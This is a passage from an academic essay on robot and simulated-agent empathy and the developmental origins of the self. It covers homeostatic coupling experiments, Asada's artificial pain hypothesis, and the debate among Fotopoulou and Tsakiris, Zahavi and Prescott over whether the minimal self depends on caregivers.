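$$D=D_{\text{self}}+w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

This is their version of homeostatic coupling, a link through which a partner's unmet needs change an agent's own regulated state. They set the coupling strength, *w*, to 0.5. The partner's hunger raises only the agent's drive and uses none of its energy. The agent learns to reduce this drive through training.

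They compared four kinds of agent. The first had no access to its partner's state. The second observed that state as an extra input, which they called cognitive empathy. The third was coupled to its partner but could not observe the partner's state, which they called affective empathy. The fourth had both the coupling and the observation. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) presents the same comparison again and adds agents that had to work out their partner's state for themselves.

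### When giving food becomes worthwhile

The simplest test imitates experiments in which Frans de Waal separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh and gave food to only one of them. The monkey with the food often let the other have some. In the simulation, the Possessor has a constant supply of food and at every step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to Low at each step in which the agent doesn't eat, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

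Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when an agent's energy is High, and at −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is Low. Going from High to Low adds 2.94 to the drive. These values are enough to work out when a Possessor that looks one step ahead should give food away.

When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, the Possessor stays High if it eats. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, which adds 0.29 to its own expected drive. But passing also lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which takes 2.94*w* off the Possessor's total drive. Passing is therefore worthwhile if 2.94*w* is greater than 0.29, that is, if *w* is above 0.1. The same reasoning covers the other cases.

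| Possessor | Partner | Cost to the Possessor of passing | Benefit to the Partner | Passing pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 2.94 | 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.29 | 10 |

At Yoshida and Man's coupling of 0.5, the Possessor should eat when its own energy is low and otherwise feed a hungry Partner. An agent that looks further ahead should help at an even weaker coupling, because one meal keeps the Partner High for ten steps on average. The Possessor's threshold for feeding a hungry Partner is ten times higher when the Possessor is hungry too. Hunger may have a similar effect in animals. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a study reporting that negative energy balance hinders helping.

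Without coupling, *w* is 0 and passing never benefits the Possessor. Observing the Partner does not change this, because it does not affect what the Possessor gains or loses. The Possessor also has no selfish reason to keep the Partner alive to prolong the episode. If it always eats, it stays High and earns no further reward for staying there, so it loses nothing when the episode ends. Yoshida and Man noted from the structure of the game that an uncoupled Possessor should always eat. Their training runs confirmed this and showed that coupled agents could find the better policy by trial and error.

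### Results in three environments

Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition of the food-sharing game. Uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's state, and their episodes stayed short. Coupled Possessors kept both agents going for long stretches, in episodes capped at 2,000 steps.

Coupled agents that could observe the Partner passed food mainly when it was Low, while those that could not observe it passed food very often, regardless of need. From the numbers above, a High Possessor that looks one step ahead at a coupling of 0.5 should pass food whenever the chance that the Partner is Low exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Two steps after the Partner was last certain to be High, that chance is already 19 per cent, so an agent that cannot observe the Partner has reason to pass food often.

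In the second environment, the Possessor moved along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left. Energy was now a continuous number with an ideal value of 0, and the episode ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. Energy fell by 0.003 per step and a meal added 0.1, so each agent needed a meal about every 33 steps to keep its energy steady. A delivery took ten steps, including the walk back. The Possessor had plenty of time to feed both, but again it learned to do so only when coupled.

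In the third environment, both agents moved around a two-dimensional field and could collect, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move. Random accidents, with a probability of 0.0005 per step, also reduced an agent's energy to −0.7 at once, leaving it about 300 steps before its energy reached −1. This is the only one of the three environments in which low energy physically stops an agent from looking after itself. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent fetching a pellet and bringing it to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help, even though each might later have needed rescuing.

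Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a smaller system with hand-written rules, where he could inspect every step. His agent, the Possessor, planned ahead and chose the actions with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. In a one-step game, it switched from eating to passing at a coupling of about 0.91. This is close to the table's threshold of 1 for two hungry agents, which makes sense because the Possessor was also short of energy. Passing left the Possessor with an energy level of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the Partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

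Sanyal then had the agent carry food along a corridor and varied how fast both agents used energy. When they used energy slowly, the agent helped its partner at every coupling he tried from 0.25 upwards. When they used it faster, the agent did not rescue its partner at any coupling, even the maximum of 1. Concern for a partner therefore did not guarantee help when food and time were short. Sanyal repeated the main runs with 64 random seeds, but his tasks contain no randomness, so the repeats checked the program and did not add evidence.

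### Learning to read a partner's hunger

In the 2024 experiments, the simulator supplied the Partner's exact energy level. Animals have to judge each other's energy from faces, voices and movements. In 2025, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent a display, a set of five numbers that the other agent could see. Both agents had the same encoder, a fixed neural network with random weights that produced the display from the agent's energy.

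The Possessor trained a second network, the decoder, to do the reverse and estimate energy from a display. It had access to its own energy and its own display, so it could train the decoder by estimating its energy from its display and correcting the error. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's display to estimate the Partner's energy, which it was never given.

The table shows the average length of episodes in the row environment after training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For comparison, an unfed Partner that started at an energy of 0 would last about 333 steps.

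| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the display only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sight of the decoded energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and sight of the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Uncoupled Possessors in effect let the Partner starve, even when they had a good estimate of its energy. Among coupled agents that could also observe the Partner, training the decoder more than doubled episode length. For agents with coupling alone, the benefit is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

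Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained decoder to work. They suggest that continuous energy levels may have contributed, since an untrained decoder did not help in the food-sharing game. One possible explanation is that even a random decoder turns the display into a number that changes with the Partner's energy. If that number happens to grow as the Partner starves, an agent that learns to reduce it will feed the Partner.

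The method depends on the two agents having similar bodies. Suppose an agent's display is a number equal to twice its energy. The Possessor learns to estimate energy by halving the display it sees. If its partner is a different model whose display is only half its energy, a starving partner at −0.8 shows −0.4, and the Possessor reads this as −0.2. It then estimates the partner's drive as 0.04 instead of 0.64. A robot that learned what distress looks like from its own motors and battery would have little basis for recognizing it in a human.

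The Possessor also has an advantage over infants because it can see its own display. An infant can feel her hunger but cannot see her face, so she cannot learn by looking at herself which expression goes with which feeling. A caregiver who mirrors her expressions could show her, as Watanabe's experiment assumed. Researchers could combine the two models by hiding the Possessor's display from it and adding a partner that copies the display. Coupling would then develop through interaction with a caregiver, unlike in Yoshida and Man's studies.

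### Asada's pain hypothesis

*Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* (Asada, 2019) starts from pain instead of hunger. Asada proposes giving a robot a nervous system for pain so that it can feel pain. As the robot develops a mirror neuron system, it may come to feel others' pain. Emotional contagion, empathy and compassion then develop, followed by a rudimentary morality, and the robot could become both a moral agent and a being to whom people owe moral consideration. *Artificial Pain*, a shorter, earlier version, included a legal system for robots as a sixth step.

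The design is modeled on human pain, in which signals from an injury travel along two routes. One leads to the somatosensory cortex, which registers the pain's location, strength and type. The other leads to areas including the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which make pain unpleasant and motivate a person to stop it. Touch can also weaken pain signals in the spinal cord, which is why rubbing a bruise helps. Asada's robot would have both routes, and touch would weaken its pain signals too. It would remember scenes in which it got hurt and learn to relieve its pain by rubbing the place or avoiding the cause.

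Asada cites a 2004 brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues to explain the step from one's own pain to another's. When people saw that a loved one was in pain, the parts of their pain network that deal with the unpleasantness of pain responded, but those that deal with its location and quality did not. Asada's robot would similarly use only its affective route for another's pain. Seeing someone in a painful situation would evoke an unpleasant state and the memory of a similar injury, and the robot would use that memory to decide how to help.

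Asada's group has built one part of this, a soft touch sensor. A silicone cylinder containing a disc full of iron particles sits above four flat coils. Pressing the cylinder moves the disc, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. The researchers rubbed the sensor with a finger and struck it with a hammer. The hammer produced a much sharper signal, so a program could easily tell the two apart.

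That is evidence that a robot could detect a potentially damaging blow. The sensor's signal was not linked to any unpleasant state, and the experiment did not involve learning or another agent. Kuehn and Haddadin had already gone further with reflexes in 2016, when they designed an artificial nervous system that makes a robot withdraw from harmful contact. But withdrawing from a hammer does not require feeling anything, so even a complete set of such reflexes would not settle whether the robot was in pain. Everything in Asada's proposal after the detection of a blow is conjecture, and he calls the moral stage a "story of fantasy". The technical problems he lists as unsolved include linking sensation to unpleasantness, recalling past pain at the sight of another's, and choosing a suitable response.

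The simulated agents give some support to his middle steps. Yoshida and Man's decoder does roughly what he wants the mirror neuron system to do, because it uses the agent's own experience to interpret another's signs. Their results also support his decision to send another's pain along the affective route. A robot that only recognised a painful situation would resemble the uncoupled Possessor, which detected that its Partner was starving but kept eating.

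### Did the designers install the concern?

Yoshida and Man's agents learned what their partner's display meant and how to deliver food. They did not learn to care whether the partner ate, because the researchers had written that into the drive. Putting the coupled drive into the formula for reward makes this plain:

$$r=r_{\text{self}}+w\,r_{\text{partner}}$$

A designer who simply paid the agent half of whatever its partner earned would get the same agent.

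Sanyal argues that coupling in his system differs from a social reward because the partner's distress enters the agent's own regulation before the planner scores anything. When he cuts that link, the agent stops helping. But one of the four quantities in the score, which he calls body-budget error, is the combined distress of both agents, so the planner subtracts points for the partner's distress even though the score has no separate term for it. Cutting an explicit social reward would also stop the helping, so his test cannot distinguish coupling from a social reward.

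Another experiment could still reveal a difference between shared internal variables and a separate social reward. Dulling the agent's response to its own distress should also dull its response to the partner's if both pass through the same variables, whereas a separate social reward would stay as strong as before.

The experiments also do not show that helping always requires coupling. Sanyal acknowledges that, with coupling at zero, information about the partner could not affect his agent's decisions, and that observation might be enough in a richer system. For example, Nagai's 2014 robot completed people's unfinished actions to reduce its own prediction errors. Unlike Sanyal's agent, though, it did not have to give up anything it needed in order to help.

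A defender of built-in coupling can answer, as with built-in facial expressions, that evolution may have built it into animals too. Newborns' contagious crying is consistent with that. A child would then start with the coupling and learn to read other people and choose when to help, as Yoshida and Man's agents did. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original ambition of affective developmental robotics. The robot's empathy would still develop by becoming more accurate and selective, but its basic concern for others would come from the designer.

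Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest how concern might arise without a coupling term. Their agent can be damaged and can die permanently. They argue that to survive for long, it should seek empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence the range of possible futures. Other agents can widen or narrow that range, so keeping a reliable partner healthy may be worth the effort. The agent would also have no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it might come to treat a well-coordinated partner as an extension of itself and look after it.

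So far this is an argument with an outline for experiments. In Yoshida and Man's field, two vulnerable agents that could have rescued each other did not learn to do so without coupling, which gives some reason for doubt. But those agents were not seeking empowerment, and they started afresh after every death. Concern based on a partner's usefulness might also be unreliable where people need it most. The Partner behind the mesh can do nothing for the Possessor, and many of the frail people in the care of robots could do nothing for the robots.

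A robot could instead learn *w* from its history with a caregiver. Researchers could start *w* at 0 and let it rise whenever the caregiver's good condition preceded an improvement in the robot's own, for example because a rested caregiver brings food sooner. Later they would stop the caregiver from feeding the robot and see whether the robot still fed the caregiver. Although the designers would write the rule for changing *w*, how much the robot cared and about whom would depend on its experience.

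### Relieving one's own distress by other means

A child upset by a boy's howling can bring him a toy or cover her ears. Both relieve her distress, but only the toy is likely to help him. An agent that learns to reduce a shared drive might choose either, so it matters why Yoshida and Man's agents never escaped.

The agents had no means of escape. The partner's true energy counted towards the agent's drive wherever the agent went in the experiments with direct coupling, and the display was always visible in the experiments that used one. The agents also could not learn to misread hunger as contentment, because the decoder was trained only to be accurate about the agent's own energy, whether or not the answer was welcome.

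If the Possessor in the row could lose sight of the display by moving away, leaving would bring a larger reward than feeding the Partner. With the Partner at −0.8 and a coupling of 0.5, the Partner contributes 0.32 to the Possessor's drive. Moving out of sight would remove all of this at once, for a reward of 32, while one meal would bring the Partner to about −0.7, for a reward of 7.5. The Possessor would lose the 32 again when it returned, but it would have little reason to return if it had its own food at the other end of the row.

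Asada's proposal runs into the same difficulty. His robot learns to avoid whatever hurts it, and he says it should also learn "to avoid or reduce others' pain". If the robot finds the sight of an injured person unpleasant, it could easily learn to stay away from injured people, as it does from hammers.

One remedy would be memory, which would let an agent keep estimating its partner's falling energy after leaving. If the partner was at −0.5 when the agent left, 100 steps without food would take it to −0.8, and the agent's estimate of its partner's drive would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. Moving away would then make the agent's own distress worse. Representing another's state without seeing it is a form of cognitive empathy. Such empathy did not produce helping by itself in these experiments, but it might stop a coupled agent from abandoning its partner.

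A researcher could test this by giving coupled agents a door through which they could leave. Some agents would respond only to the partner's display, and others would keep an estimate of the partner's need. If the second group kept delivering food with the door open while the first group left, the second group's helping would depend on that estimate as well as on the discomfort of watching the partner.

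### Whose hunger is it?

The coupled drive is a single number that does not distinguish the Possessor's hunger from the Partner's. If *w* is 1, the drive is 3.05 whether the Possessor is hungry and the Partner well fed, or the Partner is hungry and the Possessor well fed. The Possessor should eat in the first case and pass the food in the second.

The coupled agents still got this right often enough to keep both parties alive, because each received its own energy level through one input and, if it could observe the Partner, the Partner's state through another. The researchers had wired in which state belonged to whom, so the agents did not have to work it out. The decoder did not work it out either, because the program always specified which display was the Partner's.

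Yoshida and Man describe coupling as affective empathy, but Asada reserves that term for agents that can tell another's state from their own. By his definition, a coupled agent has something closer to emotional contagion, along with a policy that happens to help. Coupled agents don't represent a self and can start helping without distinguishing self from other. This avoids the circularity that threatens Asada's account, but it also means that their success cannot show that shared distress teaches an agent to make that distinction.

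Their set-up could test that idea if researchers showed the agent both displays without labels and in random positions. To find its own display, the agent would have to notice which one changed along with its energy level, much as Chen and colleagues' robot found its own silhouette by matching it with its joint angles. It could then attribute the other display, and the accompanying distress, to the partner. If coupled agents learned to do this sooner than uncoupled agents that had seen the same displays, sharing a partner's distress would have helped them distinguish themselves from the partner.

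## Whether the earliest self depends on other people

Each of Yoshida and Man's agents had an input for its own energy before it had a partner to care about. Damasio's theory also starts with the organism's own body, and it treats a father as one more object that changes that body. In *Mentalizing homeostasis*, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) argue that other people help form even the most basic feelings of being an embodied subject. They disagree with theorists, including Damasio, who trace the self's beginnings to processes within a single infant.

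Both sides usually frame the question around the minimal self, which is the self at a single moment, without memories or thoughts about itself. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) defines it by the sense that this body is mine (ownership) and the sense that I am causing this movement (agency), and relates it to Damasio's core self. Other writers use the term for something simpler or more complex, and much of the dispute comes from these differences in definition.

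### An infant who cannot regulate her own body

The least controversial part of Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's argument is its first premise, that infants cannot keep their bodily states within a healthy range by themselves. A newborn can suck, sweat, shiver and cry, and she can learn that turning away from a bright lamp makes the light dimmer. But she cannot fetch food or move somewhere warmer, so none of her movements will raise her blood sugar by itself. *Humming and Homeostasis*, a 2026 review, also states that very young infants struggle to regulate temperature, feeding and stress on their own.

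The next premise is that caregivers regulate the infant's physiology with their bodies. When an infant's blood sugar falls, she cries and kicks until someone feeds her, and feeding also brings warmth, a smell, a voice and being held. In a 2013 study by Esposito and colleagues, infants under six months stopped crying and their hearts slowed when their mothers carried them while walking, compared with when their mothers held them while sitting. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris assume that a mother understands her baby's mental state equally well in both positions, so they attribute the effect to what her body does. They therefore say that the minimal self depends on "other interacting bodies" and not on the caregiver's insight.

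Fotopoulou and Tsakiris give touch special importance because it carries two kinds of information. Fast nerve fibres carry information about where and how something is pressing on the skin. C-tactile fibres respond to slow stroking, at about 1 to 10 centimetres a second, and their signals reach the insula, which registers the state of the body. Nine-month-olds' heart rates slowed when researchers stroked their skin at this speed but not at other speeds. A caress therefore gives the infant information about her skin and her inner state at the same moment, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris speculate that this helps her experience the skin as her boundary.

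For their third premise, which concerns learning, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris rely on active inference, as Cittern and colleagues did for their simulated infants. The brain's expectations about what causes its sensations make up a generative model, which it can test by acting. An adult can test her expectations about hunger by eating, but an infant can only cry and find out what somebody else does. She therefore learns what hunger is like and what ends it partly from her caregiver's behaviour. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris conclude that the feelings of hunger, cold and pain have social origins. Since they take such feelings to be the core of the minimal self, they also conclude that other people help to constitute it.

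They also suggest how expectations about people could alter a feeling as private as pain. In their framework, the brain weights each source of information by its precision, meaning how reliable it takes the source to be. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{felt pain}=\frac{\pi_e E+\pi_s S}{\pi_e+\pi_s}$$

*E* is the pain the person expects, *S* is the signal from the injury, and the two values of π are their precisions. Suppose a child expects a pain of 2 and her scraped knee signals 8. If the signal is three times as precise as the expectation, she feels 6.5. If her father's presence lowers the signal's precision to match the expectation's, she feels 5 from the same scrape.

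Experiments with adults show that another person's touch or presence can reduce or increase pain, depending on attachment style. People who scored high on attachment anxiety, and so crave reassurance, felt less pain when someone stroked them slowly. People who scored high on attachment avoidance felt more pain when someone stroked them or when their romantic partner was in the room. Three independent studies found that slow stroking also strengthens the rubber-hand illusion, in which people watch a rubber hand being stroked in time with their own hidden hand and begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

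These results support the idea that other people affect bodily feeling, but the participants were adults, who already have a self. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris assume that the adults' attachment styles formed in childhood, and acknowledge that they knew of no systematic developmental study of affective touch and the minimal self. *Development of interoception*, a 2026 review of mothers' touch, still says only that the infant's sense of her inner body "may be inherently relational".

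A caregiver can also cause an infant's relief without the infant's model representing a caregiver. *Self-regulation and Beyond* argues that a young infant does not experience her relief as coming from someone else, and may not clearly distinguish the soothing presence from herself. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris can accept this, since they expect perfect synchrony to blur the line between infant and caregiver, and the inevitable mismatches, and perhaps turn-taking, to establish it. But if they are right about the blurring, the infant's earliest model includes the father's regulating hands without representing him as a separate person.

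### Shared regulation before birth

In *The ‘First Prior’*, Ciaunica, Constant and colleagues (2021) point out that every human being first develops inside another human body, which they call co-embodiment, and that the two bodies regulate themselves together, which they call co-homeostasis. What the mother eats affects the foetus, and when she is distressed, the stress hormone cortisol passes from her blood into the foetus's. On this account, newborns' ability to tell their own touch from someone else's may already have a social history, even though it looks like evidence for a self that precedes social life.

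Research on foetal movement offers evidence for both sides. *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero* (Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica, 2024) describes an ultrasound study in which foetuses, between 14 and 22 weeks, came to move their hands more slowly towards the eyes than towards the mouth. By 24 weeks, foetuses open their mouths before the hand arrives. They also spend time touching the edge of the part of the head that has a nerve supply, and their hands follow that edge as it moves during growth. These behaviours look like an organism learning about its own body by itself. Late in pregnancy, however, foetuses moved less when their mother touched her abdomen, but not when another adult did.

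D'Adamo, Dall'Asta and colleagues found in *Prenatal behavioral contagion through maternal yawning and fetal resonance* that foetuses yawned more when their mothers yawned. The timing was more coherent in real pairs than when the researchers matched each foetus's record with another woman's. Since a foetus cannot see its mother yawn, some bodily signal presumably connects them. This is evidence that the two are coupled, but not that the coupling helps to form a self.

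Not everything the womb contributes counts as regulation by another person. Georgie and colleagues describe a simulated foetus, with a model of the cortex and spinal cord, that formed better maps of its body inside a simulated womb than outside it. The advantage came from regular patterns of movement and touch, which an elastic container of warm water might supply equally well.

Co-homeostasis may be harder to learn from than care after birth. A hungry infant cries, waits and is relieved, which gives her a change to explain. The placenta delivers food more or less continuously, without the foetus having to signal for it. *The fetus/infant*, a 2026 paper, proposes to describe mother and foetus as two coupled generative models, each affecting what the other senses. This could make the idea of co-homeostasis precise enough to test, but it would not explain how the foetus becomes a separate agent,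 because the model assumes two agents from the start.

### Zahavi's reply

The philosopher Dan Zahavi denies that anyone acquires a minimal self from other people. He opens an article, *Self and Other*, with Meltzoff and Moore, who rejected the view that infants are "initially selfless" and become selves through social interaction. His own argument is that experience is always there for a subject. An infant in pain feels the pain herself, whether or not she recognises herself, has the concept "me" or contrasts herself with her father. Zahavi uses "minimal self" to mean only this feature of experience. On this view, a conscious state is "simultaneously self-disclosing or self-revealing", a phrase that Fotopoulou and Tsakiris quote.

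Learning need not involve experience. The robot that Watanabe and colleagues taught to read faces presumably learned without any, and a brain might likewise do a good deal of learning, some of it from a caregiver, before its first experience. This weakens one argument against social accounts of the self's origin, which holds that an infant must first feel something before she can learn from her father's care that her feelings are hers, and that this first feeling is already hers. Zahavi could accept that some learning comes before experience and still say that the first experience, whenever it occurs, has a subject, and that the caregiver is one of its causes and not part of it.

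Fotopoulou and Tsakiris concede much of this. They believe that evolution supplies the capacity for a minimal, affective consciousness and that caregivers determine "the particular quality of its experiential states". In their view, an infant without caregivers would be dead, not an unconscious "zombie". Zahavi asks why there is anyone for whom the states have a quality, whereas Fotopoulou and Tsakiris ask why the states have this quality and not another. Both call the answer the minimal self, but Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's evidence could be entirely correct without bearing on Zahavi's claim.

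Some philosophers disagree with Zahavi directly. In *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant contrasts him with Higgins, who holds that the minimal and the socially constituted self are equally basic in human beings. In *Sociality and the minimal self*, Bower objects that an asocial minimal self makes it hard to understand how the self is unified, and that Zahavi's idea of what a social self could be is too narrow. The objection about unity is fair, because if the infant's minimal self is not social at all and the five-year-old's self is entirely social, we need an explanation of why they are the same self. But the difficulty of connecting the two doesn't show that the infant's self was social.

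Zahavi also responded directly to Fotopoulou and Tsakiris in *Embodied mentalization and selfhood* (Zahavi and Rochat, 2017), written with Rochat, whose work on newborns' sense of their bodies supports an early self. Zahavi and Rochat ask whether Fotopoulou and Tsakiris pay enough attention to development and to how self-awareness and relations with others influence each other. This mutual influence suggests a less one-sided picture than either "self first" or "others first".

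### Prescott on what the brainstem supplies

In *Developmental Scaffolding of the Sense of Self*, an abstract for a talk, Tony Prescott (2026) divides the self into a spatial perspective centred on the body and a sense that experience is unified over time. He argues that, for both, subcortical systems available from birth support the core abilities and "scaffold" the versions that the cortex acquires later. Rooting illustrates how this could work. For a newborn to turn towards a touch on her left cheek, her nervous system must already place the touch relative to her body, and every turn then gives her cortex a well-organised example to learn from.

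The timing of brain development is consistent with Prescott's view that the earliest self does not depend on other people. Georgie and colleagues report that brain scans of infants under five weeks show activity mainly in subcortical regions and the sensorimotor cortex, and that higher cortical systems become the main controllers of behaviour at around two months. Comparisons with other species support Prescott's view more strongly. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska cite the proposal of Jékely and colleagues that all bilaterians, a group that includes worms, insects and people, have an elementary sense of self because they distinguish the effects of their own movements from other events. Many of these animals hatch from eggs that no parent tends, so if they do have this sense of self, it does not require caregivers.

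In *Social regulation of allostasis*, Atzil and Barrett (2017) propose that the brain's social capacities develop while caregivers support the infant's allostasis, the regulation that anticipates the body's needs, rather than coming from inborn modules. This need not contradict Prescott, who is concerned with where the infant is and whether her experience is coherent. A newborn could have a point of view because of her brainstem and still learn from her father what being hungry is like. Prescott's account does count against the stronger idea that social regulation produces the whole minimal self. A defender of Ciaunica and colleagues can still point out that "available from birth" does not account for the nine months of shared regulation during pregnancy.

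### Survival, content and being a subject

"The self depends on other people" can mean that others keep the infant alive, that they shape the content of her self-model, or that their involvement is part of what makes her a subject at all. The third claim is about constitution rather than causation. A girl depends on her parents for food that she could in principle have got elsewhere, but she can't be a sister without a sibling, because having one is part of what being a sister is. The third claim is that being a subject depends on other people in a similar way to being a sister.

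Staff in a badly understaffed institution might prop up an infant's bottle every four hours, keep the room warm and change her, but seldom hold her or come when she cries. A robot on its own might drive to a charger when its battery is low and to a shaded corner when its motors overheat. Cañamero's Lego robots came close to this when they operated alone.

The survival claim holds for infants but not for robots with a working charger. Even for infants, it establishes only a need for certain kinds of care, some of which incubators and feeding tubes already supply for premature babies. The claim therefore shows that a human body needs regulation it cannot provide on its own, but it cannot by itself show that a self needs other people.

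The claim about content is plausible for the infant, because she can still learn from care given on a schedule. She can learn that hunger ends after a while, whatever she does, whereas an infant whose father comes when she cries can learn that crying ends it. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris say that infants would develop a minimal self "of some quality" with a mentally absent caregiver as well as with a highly responsive one, and the selves of these two infants might differ in that quality. The robot's self-model connects a low battery with a drive across the room and includes no other people. It shows that a system can have a model of its own regulated body without learning it from others, but not that infants do.

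Whether other people help make an infant a subject is much harder to test. An infant who has had little company surely feels pain no less than other infants do, which is a problem for the view that being a subject grows with the amount of care. A defender of that view can reply that a little care is enough, and that the infant also spent nine months inside her mother. There is no human case without other people to compare, because infants who receive no care die and every infant develops inside another person's body. A robot that developed without other people would provide such a case if anyone knew that it was a subject. Zahavi's view doesn't settle that, because it implies that if the robot has experiences they are someone's, but leaves open whether it has any.

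### An experiment on the content of a self-model

Researchers can use robots to test at least the claim about content, because they can raise identical robots with and without a caregiver. Each robot would have noisy sensors for energy and temperature, touch-sensitive skin and a network that learns to predict all of these signals. Each would be unable to reach a charger unaided and could only call for help, so the robot raised alone would not have a more capable body than the others.

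The solitary robot's call would switch on a machine that recharges it, and the robot would stroke its own skin while it charges. A caregiver would recharge and stroke the second robot when it calls. The third robot's caregiver would give the same number of charges and strokes, but at random times. Suppose each robot calls in 20 out of 100 periods and receives 16 charges.

| | Solitary | Responsive caregiver | Random caregiver |
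|---|---|---|---|
| Source of touch | Its own hand | Caregiver | Caregiver |
| Chance of relief after a call | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Chance of relief without a call | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Relief depends equally on the robot's calling in the solitary and responsive conditions, but only the responsive condition involves another body. The random condition provides as much care as the responsive one, but without answering the robot's need. Research on infants suggests that both differences matter. Langfur, in *Cogitor ergo sum*, mentions Gergely's argument that babies in the live-and-replayed video studies were reacting to contingency alone, as they might to a mobile tied to their foot. But Langfur also cites a finding that babies smile only half as much at a contingent partner who makes no eye contact. He adds that the replay effect appears only if the experimenter waits for a lively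 exchange before starting the replay. It would therefore be worth switching some robots from responsive to random care halfway through, to distinguish the effects of losing an expectation from those of never having formed one.

In the random condition, an average of only 3.2 of the robot's 20 calls coincide with a charge. It would therefore spend much more time short of energy, and its self-model might differ because its body was in a worse state. Giving all three robots a small constant supply of energy would keep the differences in energy within a safe range. The researchers could then compare robots whose energy levels had changed in similar ways over time.

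The experiment should test whether the robots' models of their own bodies differ when no caregiver is present. Other differences, such as the second robot expecting a caregiver, would prove little, since any network learns different things from different data. The researchers would stop the visits, put every robot in the same bodily state and have each network predict its robot's energy over the next hour. They could then make the battery drain faster and see which robot adjusted first. They could also touch the robots and measure sensory attenuation, which Georgie and colleagues list as a possible measure of a minimal self. People feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, and a robot that had learned the same distinction should predict its own touches better than touches from others.

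Fotopoulou and Tsakiris should expect the responsive robot to differ from the other two, especially in its predictions about energy and temperature. If it differed from the random robot but matched the solitary one, the effect would depend on reliable relief, which a machine could provide. Prescott's account suggests also giving all three robots a simple built-in reflex for turning towards a touch. They might then locate touches on their bodies equally well however they had grown up, even if their models of hunger differed. That result would support Prescott's account for the part of the self that locates touch, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's for the part that models hunger.

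No outcome of the experiment would show whether other people help to make something a subject. The experiment measures only what a network predicts, and Zahavi can accept any result. All three robots might be subjects, or none. Even a perfect detector of experience would not settle the question. If it responded to the solitary robot, then subjects in general would not need others, though human ones still might. If it responded only to the robot with the responsive caregiver, that would show that such care can cause a subject to exist, but not that the caregiver is part of the subject, just as an oven bakes bread without becoming part of the loaf. If the detector still responded after the researchers sent the caregiver away, a defender of the constitutive claim could say that the caregiver remained part of the robot through its history, and no detector reading would disprove this.

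## Robot results compared with Damasio's three layers

Damasio's theory covers experience, and it also specifies what a brain has to map and what each layer of the self needs from the layer below. Researchers can look for that organisation in a robot's program, although no instrument can detect experience.

### A requirement for each layer

In the 1999 version of Damasio's theory, a protoself needs a map of the regulated states of a body that can be harmed, and the map has to keep updating whatever else the robot is doing. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low has a very small part of this. It tracks a quantity it depends on, but it has no map that combines charge, temperature and damage to represent the condition of one body.

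A core self needs a representation of an object changing that map. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy box and its left motor warms from 40 to 60 degrees. To meet the requirement, the robot has to represent that the motor was cool, the box arrived and the motor then became hot. It could then learn to avoid the box, which it would have no reason to do if a radiator had warmed the motor. A safety switch that cuts the power at 60 degrees would not meet the requirement because it does not represent the box, nor would a camera program that recognises boxes but does not represent the heat.

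To have an autobiographical self, a robot must recall past episodes and relate them to its present self. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) describes Damasio's core consciousness as too short-lived to form complex plans over hours, so such plans also require memory. Suppose the robot used 30 per cent of its battery climbing a ramp last month and now has 25 per cent left. To decide whether to try again, it has to recall how much of its own battery the climb used and compare that with its present condition. A log that records only that it reached the top would not help. If its motors have worn since then, it should also expect the climb to use more battery this time.

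### The exploring robot, the mirroring robot and the coupled agents

The table shows how these requirements apply to the Nao that explored toys on a tabletop, the robot that learned from a caregiver's mirrored expressions, and the simulated agents whose drive included a partner's hunger.

| | Exploring robot | Mirroring robot | Coupled agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of regulated bodily states | No. Arousal measures how unfamiliar a scene is to two networks | No. Pleasure and arousal are coordinates that events change | Partly. Each agent receives its own energy level, which has to stay in range |
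| Representation of an object changing those states | No. The adaptive version estimates how reliably its calls bring comfort | No. It links its states with the faces that follow them | No. Training uses the change in drive, but not its cause |
| Remembered episodes related to the present self | No | No | No |

The exploring Nao acts to lower its arousal, but that arousal comes from learning error and not from the state of its body. If its battery were nearly flat and its joints were overheating, its arousal would stay low as long as the cube in front of it was familiar. Hiolle's later Nao came closer to having a protoself, because unsatisfied hunger raised its arousal.

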